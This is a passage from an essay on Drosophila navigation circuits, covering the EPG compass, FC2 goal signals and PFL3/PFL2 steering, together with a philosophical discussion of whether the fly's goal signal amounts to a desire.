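Hunger also makes flies look for food more, eat more, walk more and sleep less, and it changes their sense of smell as well as their sense of taste. Inagaki notes that it also affects how flies form and use memories associated with food. The effect on memory is probably the most important for this question, because a desire should combine with whatever the animal has learned. If two flies have learned to associate different odours with sugar, the same hunger should send them to different places.

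Persistence is weaker evidence of desire than it seems. Sayin, De Backer and their colleagues found that hungry flies on a treadmill kept following a food odour, and tried harder over repeated trials, although they never got any food. This shows a strong drive, but it doesn't show that the drive takes account of what the fly has learned. A fly that had learned from those failures should have started to give up on that odour.

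Hunger may not be a single state. Inagaki's two taste pathways work independently. In worms, Baskoylu, Kundra and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing a behavioral state*, found that repeated unpleasant stimuli produce a lasting change in behaviour that looks like a single state, but that separate neurons maintain different parts of it. Some of these neurons change the worm's speed, and others make it more responsive to the next unpleasant stimulus. If hunger in flies is similar, "it wants food" may be a convenient name for several changes that usually happen together, rather than for something that causes them.

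Biologists could test this in well-fed flies. Releasing dopamine onto a fly's sugar-sensing neurons should make it extend its proboscis to weaker sugar, but probably wouldn't make it move towards an odour it had learned to associate with food. A signal that did both, whichever odour the fly had learned, would be a much better candidate for a desire.

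## How does a fly's brain hold and use a goal direction?

Hunger changes how a fly responds to food, but it doesn't determine which way the fly should walk to find it. Flies keep track of directions in the central complex, a group of connected structures with about 3,000 neurons in the middle of the brain. Biologists understand one circuit there well enough to describe it with equations. In this circuit, EPG neurons signal which way the fly is facing, FC2 neurons signal its goal direction, and PFL3 neurons compare the two and steer the fly.

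### A compass in the brain

*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues, 2021) maps the central complex of a female fly. The EPG neurons there form a ring, and a patch of activity, called a bump, moves around the ring like a compass needle. The direction that each part of the ring represents differs from fly to fly.

The bump can track the fly's turns even without landmarks. The usual explanation is that the ring is an attractor network, in which neighbouring neurons excite each other and so sustain the bump, while inhibition across the whole ring stops a second bump from forming. The wiring that Hulse and colleagues found resembles such a network.

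Other neurons carry copies of the heading signal to the fan-shaped body, which has a row of columns running from left to right. The position of a bump of FC2 activity along this row also represents a compass direction, and shifting the bump by half the structure's width roughly reverses that direction.

Both signals use directions fixed to the world, like north and south. The fly steers by turning to its own left or right, so the circuit has to convert these directions into a left or right turn command.

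### Separating the goal from the heading

When a fly is walking on course, its heading matches its goal direction, so a recording can't show which of the two a neuron represents. Peter Mussells Pires and colleagues separated them in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* by rotating the scene around the fly. Their flies walked on a floating ball in front of a screen showing a bright vertical bar. The bar moved as the fly turned, so it behaved like a distant landmark such as the sun. Flies often choose a seemingly arbitrary angle to the bar and keep to it for hundreds of body lengths.

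Every two minutes the team made the bar jump by 90° and held it still for two seconds. To the fly, this should look as if it has suddenly turned. Flies typically slowed down and then turned back to their old course, which suggests that their goal hadn't changed. On average, the EPG bump moved by about 90° with the bar, while the FC2 bump stayed where it was.

The main analysis used only 7% of the trials, 14 from five flies with EPG recordings and 17 from seven flies with FC2 recordings. The team kept a trial only if the signal was clear, the fly had been walking steadily and it later returned to within 30° of its old course. Requiring a return is reasonable because a fly that doesn't return may have changed its goal. Looser rules that kept 59% of trials gave much the same result.

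FC2 activity could instead be a running average of the fly's recent headings. An average over a minute, for example, would hardly change during a two-second jump. The FC2 bump sometimes moves quickly, so it isn't simply slow to change, but the rotation experiment alone can't show that the fly uses this activity to decide where to go.

### Setting the goal with light

To test this, Mussells Pires and colleagues made the FC2 neurons sensitive to light and aimed a laser at two places in the fan-shaped body, about half its width apart, lighting each in turn for 30 seconds. If the position of the bump sets the goal, the flies should have switched between two nearly opposite headings.

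Across 16 flies, the average headings for the two places differed by 166°, close to the 173° the team predicted from where it had aimed the laser. Ten control flies without the light-sensitive protein didn't switch headings in this way.

Changing FC2 activity redirected the fly, which suggests that this activity is more than a record of where the fly had been going. The flies tended to turn until they reached a particular heading and then hold it. If the neurons simply commanded a turn to one side, we would expect the flies to keep turning for as long as the light was on. Flies that were standing still beforehand took longer to reach the new heading or were less likely to reach it, so the effect of the signal depends partly on what the fly is already doing.

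### How PFL3 neurons compare the two directions

A fly has 24 PFL3 neurons. Half project to the right side of the brain and half to the left, and on both sides they connect to descending neurons that steer the fly. In Mussells Pires and colleagues' model, the fan-shaped body has 12 columns, each with one right-projecting and one left-projecting PFL3 neuron. The two neurons in a column receive the same goal input, but their heading inputs come from different places, so they respond best to different headings.

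The team recorded from single PFL3 neurons while flies walked. Each neuron's voltage rose and fell smoothly with the fly's heading, while the number of spikes depended on both the heading and the goal. The firing of left-projecting neurons varied most with heading when the goal was 50° to 70° to the left of their preferred heading, and right-projecting neurons showed the opposite pattern.

The model gives each neuron's firing rate $r$ as

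$$r = f\big(\cos(H - H_{pref}) + d\cos(G - G_{pref})\big)$$

$H$ is the fly's heading and $G$ is its goal. $H_{pref}$ and $G_{pref}$ are the heading and goal that excite this neuron most. Each cosine term measures how closely the heading or goal matches the one that excites the neuron most. It is 1 when the two directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The number $d$ sets the goal's weight relative to the heading, and the function $f$ converts the total input into a firing rate.

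Fitting this equation to the recordings gave $d = 0.63$ and an $f$ that is almost flat for low inputs and then rises. The equation accounted for 95% of the variation in the neurons' average responses, but only about 30% of the variation from one fiftieth of a second to the next, probably because spike timing is partly random.

To model all 24 neurons together, the team took the preferred directions from the connectome and kept $d$ and $f$ from the recordings. Neither source alone would have been enough, and the two differ somewhat. The connectome implies that a neuron's preferred heading and preferred goal are 67.5° apart on average, whereas the recordings gave 48°. The team suggests that errors in estimating the preferred headings may partly explain the difference.

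### A worked example

Rounder numbers make the calculation easier to follow. Suppose $d = 1$, the 12 columns have preferred goals 30° apart, and $f$ squares its input. Angles to the right are positive. In every column, the right-projecting neuron prefers a heading 60° to the left of the column's preferred goal, and the left-projecting neuron prefers a heading 60° to the right.

Now suppose the goal is at 0° and the fly is heading 30° too far to the right. These are the inputs and outputs in two opposite columns:

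| Column's preferred goal | Input to right-projecting neuron | Input to left-projecting neuron | Right output (squared) | Left output (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.87 | 1.00 | 3.48 |
| 180° | −1.00 | −1.87 | 1.00 | 3.48 |

In the 0° column, both neurons receive a goal input of 1. The right-projecting neuron prefers a heading of −60°, which is 90° from the fly's actual heading, so its heading input is 0. The left-projecting neuron prefers +60°, which is 30° from the fly's heading, so its heading input is 0.87.

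Adding up all 12 columns gives a total output of 12 on the right and about 22.4 on the left. Right minus left is about −10.4, so the fly turns left, back towards its goal. For any heading and goal, the totals are

$$R = 12 + 12\cos(H - G + 60^\circ), \qquad L = 12 + 12\cos(H - G - 60^\circ)$$

and the steering signal is the difference between them:

$$R - L = -24\,\sin(60^\circ)\,\sin(H - G)$$

When the fly is on course, both totals are 18 and the signal is zero. The signal depends only on the difference between heading and goal, so the same 24 neurons can steer the fly in any direction.

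The steering signal exists because $f$ is curved. If $f$ were linear, so that a neuron's output was proportional to its input, every pair of opposite columns would cancel, as the inputs in the 0° and 180° columns do in the table. Both totals would be zero whatever the fly's heading and goal, and the fly would get no signal to turn.

Squaring avoids this because $(a + b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab$. If $a$ is the heading input and $b$ is the goal input, the first two terms add up to 12 on each side of the brain, so they don't affect steering. The last term multiplies heading by goal, and its total depends on how far apart the two directions are. The neurons only add their inputs, but their curved response approximates multiplication.

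Squaring is a simplification because it makes a strongly inhibited neuron fire as much as a strongly excited one, whereas a real neuron would go quiet. With the fitted version of $f$, the inputs in the table would produce about 31 and 76 spikes per second in the 0° column and less than one in the 180° column. The left side still fires more, because this curve also bends upwards.

### Testing whether PFL3 neurons steer

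In walking flies, the activity of PFL3 neurons on each side of the brain largely matched the full model's predictions. Activity on each side was highest when the fly was about 70° off course, and an increase on one side came about a tenth of a second before a turn to that side. This timing is consistent with a steering command, but a signal that did not cause the turn could also have preceded it.

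Stimulating PFL3 neurons is a better test of whether they cause turning. When Mussells Pires and colleagues activated these neurons on one side of the brain, flies turned towards that side in 92% of trials. Activating similar-looking neurons called PFL1 didn't make flies turn, so strong activity on one side isn't enough on its own to cause turning.

The team also silenced some of the PFL3 neurons. They expected little effect on flies that could choose their own course, because the remaining neurons might still support a few directions. So they designed a task in which flies had to remember several directions. Wind blew from a fixed direction relative to the bar for 30 seconds, and the flies faced into it. The wind then stopped and the bar jumped by 180°. Normal flies usually turned back to the direction the wind had come from, and some did so for all six directions tested.

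Flies with silenced EPG neurons could face the wind while it was blowing but could not return to that direction after it stopped. A fly apparently needs its compass to use a remembered direction, but not to turn into wind that it feels.

Flies with some PFL3 neurons silenced held on average between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer of the six directions correctly than normal flies, depending on the experiment. The model predicts a loss of this size if 7 to 17 of the 24 neurons stop working, and staining suggested that the toxin had reached about ten. The match is fairly impressive for such a small effect, but it isn't conclusive because the toxin also reached some other types of neuron.

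### What happens when the fly faces the wrong way?

The steering signal in the worked example has a flaw. A fly 150° off course gets a signal of −10.4, the same as a fly only 30° off course. At 180° the signal is zero, so a fly facing directly away from its goal would get no signal to turn, a problem engineers call "false nulling".

Real flies don't behave like this. In *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) also had flies walk in a virtual scene and rotated it around them. The flies turned fast when they were facing away from their goal, and they turned at least as fast after a 180° rotation as after a 90° one.

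The team traced this to PFL2 neurons, which receive almost the same inputs as PFL3 neurons but send their output to both sides of the brain. Their heading input is shifted by 180°, so they should be most active when the fly faces away from its goal. With the same squaring as before, 12 such neurons would have a total output of

$$12 - 12\cos(H - G)$$

This is 0 on course, 1.6 at 30° off course, 22.4 at 150° and 24 at 180°. The PFL2 neurons therefore distinguish a 30° error from a 150° error, which the steering signal alone could not.

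Recordings confirmed that PFL2 activity is lowest when the fly faces its goal and highest when it faces the other way. When Westeinde and colleagues activated the PFL2 neurons artificially, flies turned, often in an unpredictable direction, and stepped backwards if they had been walking forwards. So these neurons make the fly turn faster but don't determine which way.

They probably do this by amplifying the difference between left and right. Both PFL2 and PFL3 neurons connect to a descending neuron on each side called DNa03, which excites the steering neuron DNa02. In the team's model, input from PFL2 pushes DNa03 into a range where it responds more steeply, so a small difference between the two sides becomes larger. When the fly faces directly away from its goal, there is no difference to amplify, but random fluctuations soon produce one. Steering this strongly all the time would make the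 fly overshoot its goal and swing from side to side.

One weakness of this study is that the team could not image PFL3 neurons alone. It imaged PFL2 and PFL3 neurons together and attributed the signal mainly to PFL3, partly because the signal matched the model's prediction for PFL3. Treating that match as independent support for the model would be rather circular, but Mussells Pires and colleagues found a similar pattern using different flies.

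Westeinde and colleagues also noticed that flies sometimes ignored a rotation. The voltage of PFL2 and PFL3 neurons changed more in flies that were holding a steady course and corrected for the rotation than in flies that were wandering and did not correct. The team suggests that the brain can strengthen or weaken the inputs to these neurons, which would let it change how vigorously a fly pursues a goal without changing the goal. They did not manipulate the strength of the inputs directly, so this is still a hypothesis.

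### Returning to a lost odour

In these experiments the flies mostly kept to one course, or the experimenters chose a new one for them. Siciliano and colleagues studied a goal the flies had to work out for themselves and change often. Their flies walked in the dark, with wind from a constant direction and a virtual corridor of vinegar odour 50 mm wide. The flies followed one edge of the corridor rather than walking up the middle, and stayed in the odour for only about five seconds at a time.

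The wind doesn't indicate where the edge is, so the flies might have found it by luck. To check, the team built artificial paths by randomly combining the stretches and turns that real flies had made outside the odour. These paths often led back to the edge, but by much longer routes.

A memory of the way back explains the difference better, and it also explains why flies kept to their old return direction after the odour had gone permanently. In that test they had ten minutes to learn the direction, and they later followed it hundreds of millimetres away from where they had last smelled the odour. They didn't search around that spot, as they might have if they had remembered a place.

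Flies can also replace this direction quickly. After following a corridor slanted one way, they rarely followed a second one slanted the other way. But they did much better after a single training session in which they received the odour whenever they walked in the direction needed to enter the second corridor. Training them in the direction that suited the first corridor didn't help, so the improvement depended on which way they were walking when they smelled the odour, not just on smelling it again.

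The early shift of the FC2 bump towards the edge of the odour also counts against the idea that FC2 activity is a running average of recent headings. In the six flies recorded, the bump matched the fly's heading inside the odour and just after the fly left. It then pointed to the edge while the EPG bump still followed the fly's actual heading. A running average shouldn't point to the edge before the fly has turned. Together with the laser experiment, this makes it much more likely that FC2 activity helps to set the fly's course.

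Silencing the EPG neurons made flies worse at returning, just as silencing the FC2 neurons did. Without EPG activity, they often wandered upwind, as flies tend to do when they have no other direction to follow.

"Goal signal" is still slightly too strong a name for FC2 activity. Siciliano and colleagues think flies may also remember the direction in which they leave the odour, but found no sign of that direction in FC2. Inside the odour, FC2 activity seems to track the fly's heading. Other neurons may guide the fly out, or the fly may simply turn upwind by reflex. Even when FC2 activity does indicate a goal, it remains an open question whether that activity amounts to a desire.

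### Where does the goal come from?

The FC2 neurons may not store the goal they signal. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw the FC2 bump drift while the fly's longer-term course seemed unchanged, which would be odd if the bump were the only record of that course. They suggest that the memory may be in the strengths of the synapses onto FC2 neurons, or in some molecular change within the neurons that recordings of their activity don't show.

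*A neural circuit architecture for rapid learning in goal-directed navigation* (Dan, Hulse and colleagues, 2024) examines how a fly acquires a goal from punishment. A preprint of the work, *Flexible control of behavioral variability mediated by an internal representation*, describes the set-up. Tethered flies flew inside a circular screen divided into four quarters. Two opposite quarters showed bars high up, and the other two showed bars low down. Whenever a fly faced one of the two patterns, a laser heated its abdomen. Flies learned to avoid that pattern within minutes and kept avoiding it after the heat stopped.

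The flies could have learned "avoid low bars" or "fly in this direction". A fly that had learned about the pattern should treat the two safe quarters alike, because they look identical, while a fly with one goal direction should prefer one of them. The real flies turned towards both safe quarters and stayed there, but did so more strongly for one than the other, a result between the two predictions.

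Dan and colleagues explained this by errors in the fly's compass. Because opposite views were identical, the EPG bump sometimes jumped by 180°, as if the fly had lost track of which way it was facing. A fly with a single goal would then sometimes aim for the wrong one of two identical views. The jumps were least common when the bump was at its preferred position and most common when it was opposite, which would explain why one quarter attracted the flies more. So the flies' behaviour fits a single goal direction and an unreliable compass. The published paper adds that flies need their heading neurons in order to change their preferred direction after punishment.

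On this account, the fly's wiring already makes it turn towards whatever goal direction it has and hold its course for longer when it faces that way, so it doesn't have to learn how to steer. Experience only has to change the goal direction, which may be why learning takes minutes. In the team's model, the goal is a pattern of synaptic strengths that changes with reward and punishment. Siciliano and colleagues propose a similar model for odours, in which the strengths change each time the fly crosses the odour's edge. Neither team measured these synapses.

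### What keeps the fly to one goal?

When Mussells Pires and colleagues used light to stimulate FC2 neurons in one part of the fan-shaped body, FC2 activity fell elsewhere, most of all in the columns furthest away. They suggested that this inhibition keeps the fly to a single goal. The FC2 neurons might select one of several competing goals and suppress the others, or they might only keep overall activity under control, which is called normalization. If two goals produced inputs of 10 and 7, a selecting circuit would keep only one of them, whereas a simple normalizing circuit might divide both by 5, leaving 2 and 1.4.

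Nanni and Lee (2026), in *How the fly holds a single goal*, searched the FlyWire connectome for the source of the inhibition. Four FB5A neurons connect to all 85 FC2 neurons about equally, whatever direction each represents. A second route, through hΔ neurons, mostly links FC2 neurons that represent opposite directions. This route is much weaker overall, but it could explain why distant columns lose more activity. Both patterns also appeared in a partial connectome from another fly.

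Nanni and Lee found no sign of the strong local excitation that sustains the compass's bump of activity. Without it, FC2 neurons probably can't select a goal the way the compass settles on one heading. Nanni and Lee then simulated the circuit with two competing goals and started the activity near one or the other. If a circuit selects between goals, the starting point should affect which one it settles on. When they added local excitation to an idealised ring, the activity's final position differed by 114° depending on where it began. With only the uniform inhibition from FB5A, the final positions hardly differed.

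They conclude that FC2 normalizes a goal that other neurons have set. The evidence for normalization depends on FB5A being inhibitory, so it is weaker than the evidence against a compass-like selector. Software predicts that FB5A releases GABA, but nobody has measured this, and Nanni and Lee think the prediction is probably wrong. FB5A might instead release glutamate, which would inhibit FC2 only if FC2 neurons have the right receptor. The mistake over APL in BANC is a good reason not to rely on such predictions.

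The hΔ route might also allow some selection, since two opposite goals could suppress each other through it. In the simulations, this route made the final positions differ by 24° at its estimated strength and by up to 38° when Nanni and Lee made it stronger. They had decided to count only differences above 60° as full selection. They don't rule out selection through this route, because its real strength is unknown.

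Nanni and Lee also cite the 166° result as evidence that a fly with two opposite goals commits to one instead of averaging them. But Mussells Pires and colleagues stimulated only one place at a time, so their flies never had to choose between two goals.

If FC2 doesn't select the goal, neurons earlier in the circuit must. Nanni and Lee think the best candidate is the network of hΔ neurons, especially a type called hΔC. These neurons supply about 28% of FC2's input, carry information about direction and excite or inhibit one another, so they might be able to hold a direction for some time. Signals about what the fly has learned can also reach them from the mushroom body, through one intermediate type of neuron. Another circuit that theorists have proposed for holding goals supplies less than 0.2% of FC2's input, so it probably isn't the direct source.

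Recordings have not settled whether hΔC neurons hold the goal. Biologists have tried to record from and manipulate these neurons, but they may have labelled a neighbouring type, hΔK, in their flies instead. Nanni and Lee propose silencing FB5A while recording from FC2 in a fly with two competing goals. If FB5A normalizes FC2 activity, silencing it should raise activity for both goals and leave the balance between them about the same. If the balance flips, the FC2 circuit helps choose between the goals.

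## Is the goal signal a desire?

FC2 activity helps set the course that a fly tries to hold. Rockefeller University's *How fruit flies control the brain's "steering wheel"* describes a circuit that signals the direction in which the fly "wishes to be oriented", but a desire is normally for something to be the case, such as having food.

The fly's circuit passes the easier tests that philosophers have proposed for representations, beliefs and desires, so it is reasonable to say that it represents directions. The evidence that FC2 activity is a desire is much weaker. The activity looks more like a decision about where to go than the desire behind that decision.

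### Is it more than a relay?

Many states in an animal's body respond reliably to something without representing it. The immune system, for example, reacts to infections, and we can explain how without saying that it represents them. The philosopher William Ramsey calls such states relay switches. His "job description challenge" is to say what a state must do inside a system to be worth calling a representation.

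Ramsey's examples are mostly states that carry information about the world. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) extends the challenge to directive states, which shape what a system does. A directive state that reliably causes one behaviour is only a trigger. For example, a motor neuron's firing makes a muscle contract but doesn't represent a command to contract.

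On Ward's account, a directive state represents an outcome only if it can bring about that outcome through different behaviours. Fine changes to the state must also produce fine changes in the outcome. One of her examples is a state in a monkey's premotor cortex, a brain region that prepares movements. The state makes the monkey grasp an object with whichever fingers and arm movement the object requires.

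FC2 activity passes this test fairly well. When Mussells Pires and colleagues used light to set the goal, the turn a fly needed to reach it depended on which way the fly was already facing. We can therefore predict where the fly will stop turning if we treat the activity as a goal direction, but not if we treat it as a relay for left turns. The evidence about small changes is weaker, because the team compared only two widely separated positions.

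This verdict assumes that left and right turns are different behaviours. Ward acknowledges that if we divide behaviours finely enough, every directive state will pass. A heart beating 80 times a minute would then be doing something different from one beating 90 times, so the heart would represent the circulation of nutrients. As one reply, she suggests counting two behaviours as different only if the system that uses the state treats them differently. Left and right turns probably qualify, since the PFL3 neurons drive them through opposite sides of the brain.

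### What was wrong when the odour had gone?

A representation can also be mistaken. Millikan (1995) says in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that explaining how this is possible is central to any theory of representation. Smoke can indicate a fire, but it isn't mistaken when there is no fire. Metapsychology's *Varieties of Meaning*, a review of one of Millikan's books, summarises Fred Dretske's proposal that natural signs become representations when they have the function of carrying information. A fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty is wrong because its function is to show how much fuel there is.

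Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, adds that content has to help explain behaviour. He argues that even if we know which neurons caused an action, we won't understand why their activity produced that kind of action unless we know what the activity represented. On his view, a state's content should help explain why the animal succeeds when the state is right and fails when it is wrong.

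The flies that Siciliano and colleagues studied show this pattern. In one experiment, the team moved the odour corridor 20 mm further away each time the fly left it. The stored direction was still right, and the flies found the odour by walking further. When the corridor bent the other way, the stored direction was wrong, and the flies rarely found the second part of the corridor. To explain both results, we have to compare the stored direction with the odour's location, which a list of firing rates would leave out.

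The accuracy of the memory also seems to matter in more natural conditions. Siciliano and colleagues simulated flies in a realistic odour plume, which was steady near its source and broken up further away. The direction in which a fly had last entered the odour predicted where it would enter next better near the source than further away. Near the source, flies that remembered this direction took shorter paths back than flies that didn't.

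The clearest case of a possible error is the flies that kept to their old return direction after losing the odour for good. If the stored direction meant only "walk that way", it was an instruction, which can go unfulfilled but can't be false, and the flies did walk that way. They were mistaken only if it also meant "the edge of the odour lies that way". They don't seem to store the distance to the edge, so they weren't wrong about that.

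A sceptic could say that the flies had no view about the odour, only a persisting motor bias. This can't be just a habit of turning left or right, because the flies held a direction relative to the wind. A better version is that experience had given the steering circuit a new set point, the value a controller maintains, and nothing had reset it. The flies would then be no more mistaken about the odour than a thermostat left at 20°C in an empty house is about whether anyone is home.

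Another experiment by Siciliano and colleagues partly distinguishes between these readings. After flies had followed a corridor running across the wind, the team replayed the same sequence of odour pulses regardless of where the flies walked. At first the flies kept heading downwind, the direction that had led back to the odour. As more pulses arrived at unpredictable angles, this preference faded and the flies went back to walking upwind. The stored direction therefore depends on which way the fly is facing when it meets the odour, as we would expect if it records where the edge is.

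But finding no odour at all had much less effect. A fly that believed the edge lay in a certain direction should become less confident after walking hundreds of millimetres that way without finding it. The set-point reading explains this persistence more easily, since nothing changes the set point until the fly meets the odour again. The stored direction may still be a record of where the odour was, but if so, the fly is poor at correcting it.

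Siciliano and colleagues recorded FC2 neurons while the odour's edge was moving, not after they had removed the odour for good. FC2 activity probably still pointed in the old direction after the removal, but the evidence of a mistake comes only from the flies' behaviour.

### Describing and directing at once

Millikan's paper offers a way to understand a state that is partly a record and partly an instruction. She calls such states pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. For example, when a hen finds food, her call brings the chicks to it. The call's descriptive content is "there is food here", and its directive content is "come here and eat". Millikan assumes that the call leads directly to action, without the chicks first forming a belief about the food and combining it with a desire to eat.

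If the hen calls when there is no food, the chicks do what the call directs but find nothing to eat. If the flies' stored direction represented anything about the odour, the best description of them after the odour vanished seems to be that they too did what the signal directed and still went wrong.

Millikan considers pushmi-pullyu representations more primitive than separate beliefs and desires. Purely descriptive states, which represent facts, and purely directive states, which represent goals, are useful only in combination, so an animal that uses either must be able to make simple practical inferences, such as deciding to go to the river because it wants water and the river has water.

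The fly's circuit partly separates describing the fly's situation from directing its behaviour. The same heading signal can lead to a left turn, a right turn or no turn, depending on the goal.

The heading signal also meets Kim Sterelny's standards for a belief-like state fairly well. As Spurrett explains in *The Natural History of Desire*, Sterelny contrasts belief-like states with simple detection systems, which link one cue directly to one response, as when a cockroach runs because a gust of air bends its hairs. Belief-like states track a condition using several kinds of evidence and can lead to a wider range of responses. The fly's compass can use a bright bar, the wind or the fly's own turns. It helps the fly steer and, if Siciliano and colleagues are right, also supplies the direction that the fly stores when it enters the odour.

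So the fly has separate signals for which way it is facing and which way it should go. Explaining the return by a belief and a desire would also require separate states for where the food smell is and wanting to reach it. FC2 activity doesn't show that separation. As the fly returns, the same signal indicates the direction of the edge and steers the fly towards it, so it could be a pushmi-pullyu representation even though the heading signal is separate.

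The division between belief and desire might exist earlier in the circuit. If the fly stores separate directions for entering and leaving the odour, as Siciliano and colleagues suggest, neurons sensitive to odour may determine which one it uses. A direction could then remain in memory while the fly does something else, which would make it more like a stored fact. This part of their account is still a hypothesis.

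Calling FC2 activity a pushmi-pullyu representation may also do little to settle whether it is a desire. Theories like Millikan's explain what a state represents by its biological function. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, these theories imply that all representations are. If he is right, the label would apply equally to a human desire. Finding out whether a fly can use the same information to pursue a different goal would be more useful.

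### Where would the desire be?

Peter Carruthers makes the most direct case that insects have beliefs and desires. In *On Being Simple Minded*, he requires belief states and desire states to be really distinct, to have parts that reflect what the states are about, and to combine in ways that depend on those parts. He doesn't think an animal has beliefs and desires merely because we can interpret it as having them.

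He gives the Australian digger wasp as an example of an insect whose behaviour doesn't meet these requirements. The wasp builds a tower over her burrow and hangs a bell-shaped entrance from it to keep out parasites. If someone drills a small hole in the tower's neck, she builds a second tower and bell on top of the hole instead of repairing it. Perception guides each step, but she seems not to understand what the structure is for.

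Honeybees are a stronger case for belief and desire, because a bee can use information about where nectar is to fly there from the hive or to fly home from the nectar, depending on its goal. Carruthers thinks a bee must make something like the simple inference in the table below, and he expects that other navigating insects have beliefs and desires too. The last column applies his scheme to a fly that has lost the smell of vinegar.

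| Part of the inference | Carruthers's bee | Fly returning to the odour |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the target | Nectar is 200 metres north of the hive | The odour's edge is to the left of the wind |
| Belief about itself | It is at the hive | It is facing upwind |
| Desire | Nectar | Food |
| Action | Fly 200 metres north | Walk to the left of the wind |

The belief about the target and the action both involve a direction, but the desire does not. FC2 activity fits the action best, because it specifies a course and steers the fly along it. It might also encode part of the belief about the target. So even if Carruthers is right that navigating insects have desires, the fly's desire would be for food, and FC2 activity would be closer to an intention to walk in a certain direction.

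Aguilera Dreyse (2011) disputes Carruthers's case for bees in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, arguing that they don't meet important conditions for having concepts. One is the generality constraint, which requires a thinker to be able to recombine its concepts freely. Carruthers replies to this kind of objection in *Invertebrate Minds* by requiring only some recombination. But even this weaker requirement is a problem for the goal signal. The position of the FC2 bump gives a direction but doesn't identify what lies in that direction. A bump that points to the edge of the vinegar could equally represent a fixed angle to a bright bar.

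Hunger is the obvious candidate for a fly's desire for food, if it has one. *Drives and Preferences* (2005), a blog post on Sterelny's work, explains his distinction between drives and preferences. A drive such as hunger can motivate an animal without representing any outcome, whereas a preference represents a state of affairs that the animal aims to bring about. Some goals, such as social status among primates, are too complex for a drive to capture because no simple pattern of sensation goes with them. A fly could return to an odour with only a drive and a direction, without representing having food.

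### The thermostat and the servomotor

A thermostat compares a set temperature with a reading and switches on the heating if the room is too cold. Daniel Dennett allows us to interpret even a thermostat as having beliefs and desires when doing so is useful. Carruthers objects that if the standard is this low, it is almost trivial that animals have beliefs and desires.

Having separate heading and goal signals doesn't distinguish the fly from a thermostat. Many thermostats have a dial for the set temperature and a separate thermometer, and a switch responds to the difference between them. Similarly, the fly's FC2 goal signal and EPG heading signal meet in the PFL3 neurons. If this arrangement were enough for a belief and a desire, many thermostats would have both.

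Westeinde and colleagues make an even closer comparison, between the fly's circuit and a resolver servomechanism, a device that keeps something pointing at a target. The device measures the difference between the current and target angles and produces a turning command that varies with the sine of that difference. The PFL3 steering signal varies in much the same way. The PFL2 neurons improve on the classic device by making the fly turn faster when it faces the wrong way, but an engineer could add that feature without giving the machine any desires.

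Westeinde and colleagues also point out that, for a single PFL2 or PFL3 neuron, the goal input is "simply a fixed bias" that makes the neuron respond more or less strongly to the heading. This is weak evidence against desires, because the inputs to a single human neuron might look just as simple. The comparison with the whole device is stronger evidence, because its engineers can explain everything it does without mentioning desires.

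Flies also hold courses with no apparent connection to anything they need. In a study of 56 flies, Westeinde and colleagues found that individuals chose different directions relative to a bright bar, with no evident reward. If FC2 activity is a desire, we would have to say that one fly wants to walk at 40° to the bar and another at 130°.

The idea that a fly desires to keep to a particular angle isn't absurd in itself, since desires can be pointless. Millikan mentions someone who desires to climb Mount Everest backward. Keeping to any straight course might also help a fly leave a place with no food. But the climber can combine that desire with beliefs about routes, equipment and the weather. In these experiments, the fly's chosen angle combines mainly with information about its heading, just as a thermostat's set point combines with the temperature.

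Shea (2022) responds to the neuroscientist John Krakauer's objection to using representations to explain behaviour when they don't seem necessary. The objection is fairly strong for a fly on an arbitrary course, since a heading, a set point and the difference between them explain most of what it does. It is weaker for a fly returning to a lost odour, because to explain when the fly succeeds we also need to know how the stored direction relates to the odour. This is a reason to call the direction a representation, but not a reason to call it a desire. Shea sets beliefs and desires aside as harder cases.

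### Findings that would change the verdict

FC2 activity would be less like the set point of one steering mechanism if it guided several kinds of action. Ward imagines an animal with a state that sends it back to its birthplace, by swimming in water and by flying in air. PFL1 neurons may steer flight as PFL3 neurons steer walking, so biologists could train a fly to follow a direction on foot and test whether the same FC2 activity guides it in the air. A positive result would strengthen the case that FC2 represents a goal direction, but it wouldn't show that the activity is a desire, since one thermostat can control both a heater and an air conditioner.

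A more informative experiment would change the value of what the fly is heading for. Carruthers describes experiments by Anthony Dickinson and colleagues in which rats learned to perform different actions for different foods. The team then made the rats ill after they had eaten one of the foods. The rats later stopped performing the action that had produced that food, even though they received no rewards during the test. They stopped only if they had encountered the food again between the illness and the test, so they apparently had to discover that they no longer liked it.

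A similar experiment could train a fly to return to two odours in different directions, then pair one odour with heat somewhere else. The fly would then be tested with both odours removed. If it had been heading for the odours because it valued them, it should stop going in the punished odour's direction but keep going in the other. A set point or motor bias should persist until something resets it. The second odour controls for the possibility that punishment simply makes the fly walk less. The fly might also need to smell the punished odour again before the test, as the rats needed to taste the food.

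A fly that failed this test could still have desires. Carruthers thinks Dickinson's standards are too strict, because an animal can have desires without having to learn the value of its goals. But passing would be good evidence that the fly's course depends on what it expects to find, which no experiment on an arbitrary heading could show.

The best result for belief-desire explanation would be a fly that learned where the edge of an odour was, later learned in another place that the odour meant heat, and then walked directly away from the remembered edge. It would have combined its old memory of the edge with a new aim, which a pushmi-pullyu representation that meant only "the odour is there, so go there" couldn't explain. Recording FC2 during the test would also help show what its activity represents. The bump of activity would be more like a belief about where the odour was if it kept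 pointing to the edge while the fly walked away, and more like an intention about where to go if it swung round to the opposite direction.

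## Do differently wired flies share one explanation?

No two flies have exactly the same brain, so an explanation that names individual neurons and synapses might fit one fly but not the next. The explanation "it was heading back to the smell" could fit both. Since the 1960s, philosophers have used contrasts like this to argue that neuroscience can't replace psychology. How well the argument works for flies depends on how much their brains differ, which biologists can now measure by comparing connectomes.

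### Octopuses and money

Multiple realizability is the claim that different physical states can constitute the same psychological state. Hilary Putnam brought it into the philosophy of mind in 1967 to challenge the view that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Multiple Realizability*). If pain is identical to a certain brain state, any creature in pain must be in that state. Putnam thought this very unlikely, because an octopus can presumably feel pain and its brain is very different from ours. If two animals shared even one psychological state but no matching brain state, the view would be false.

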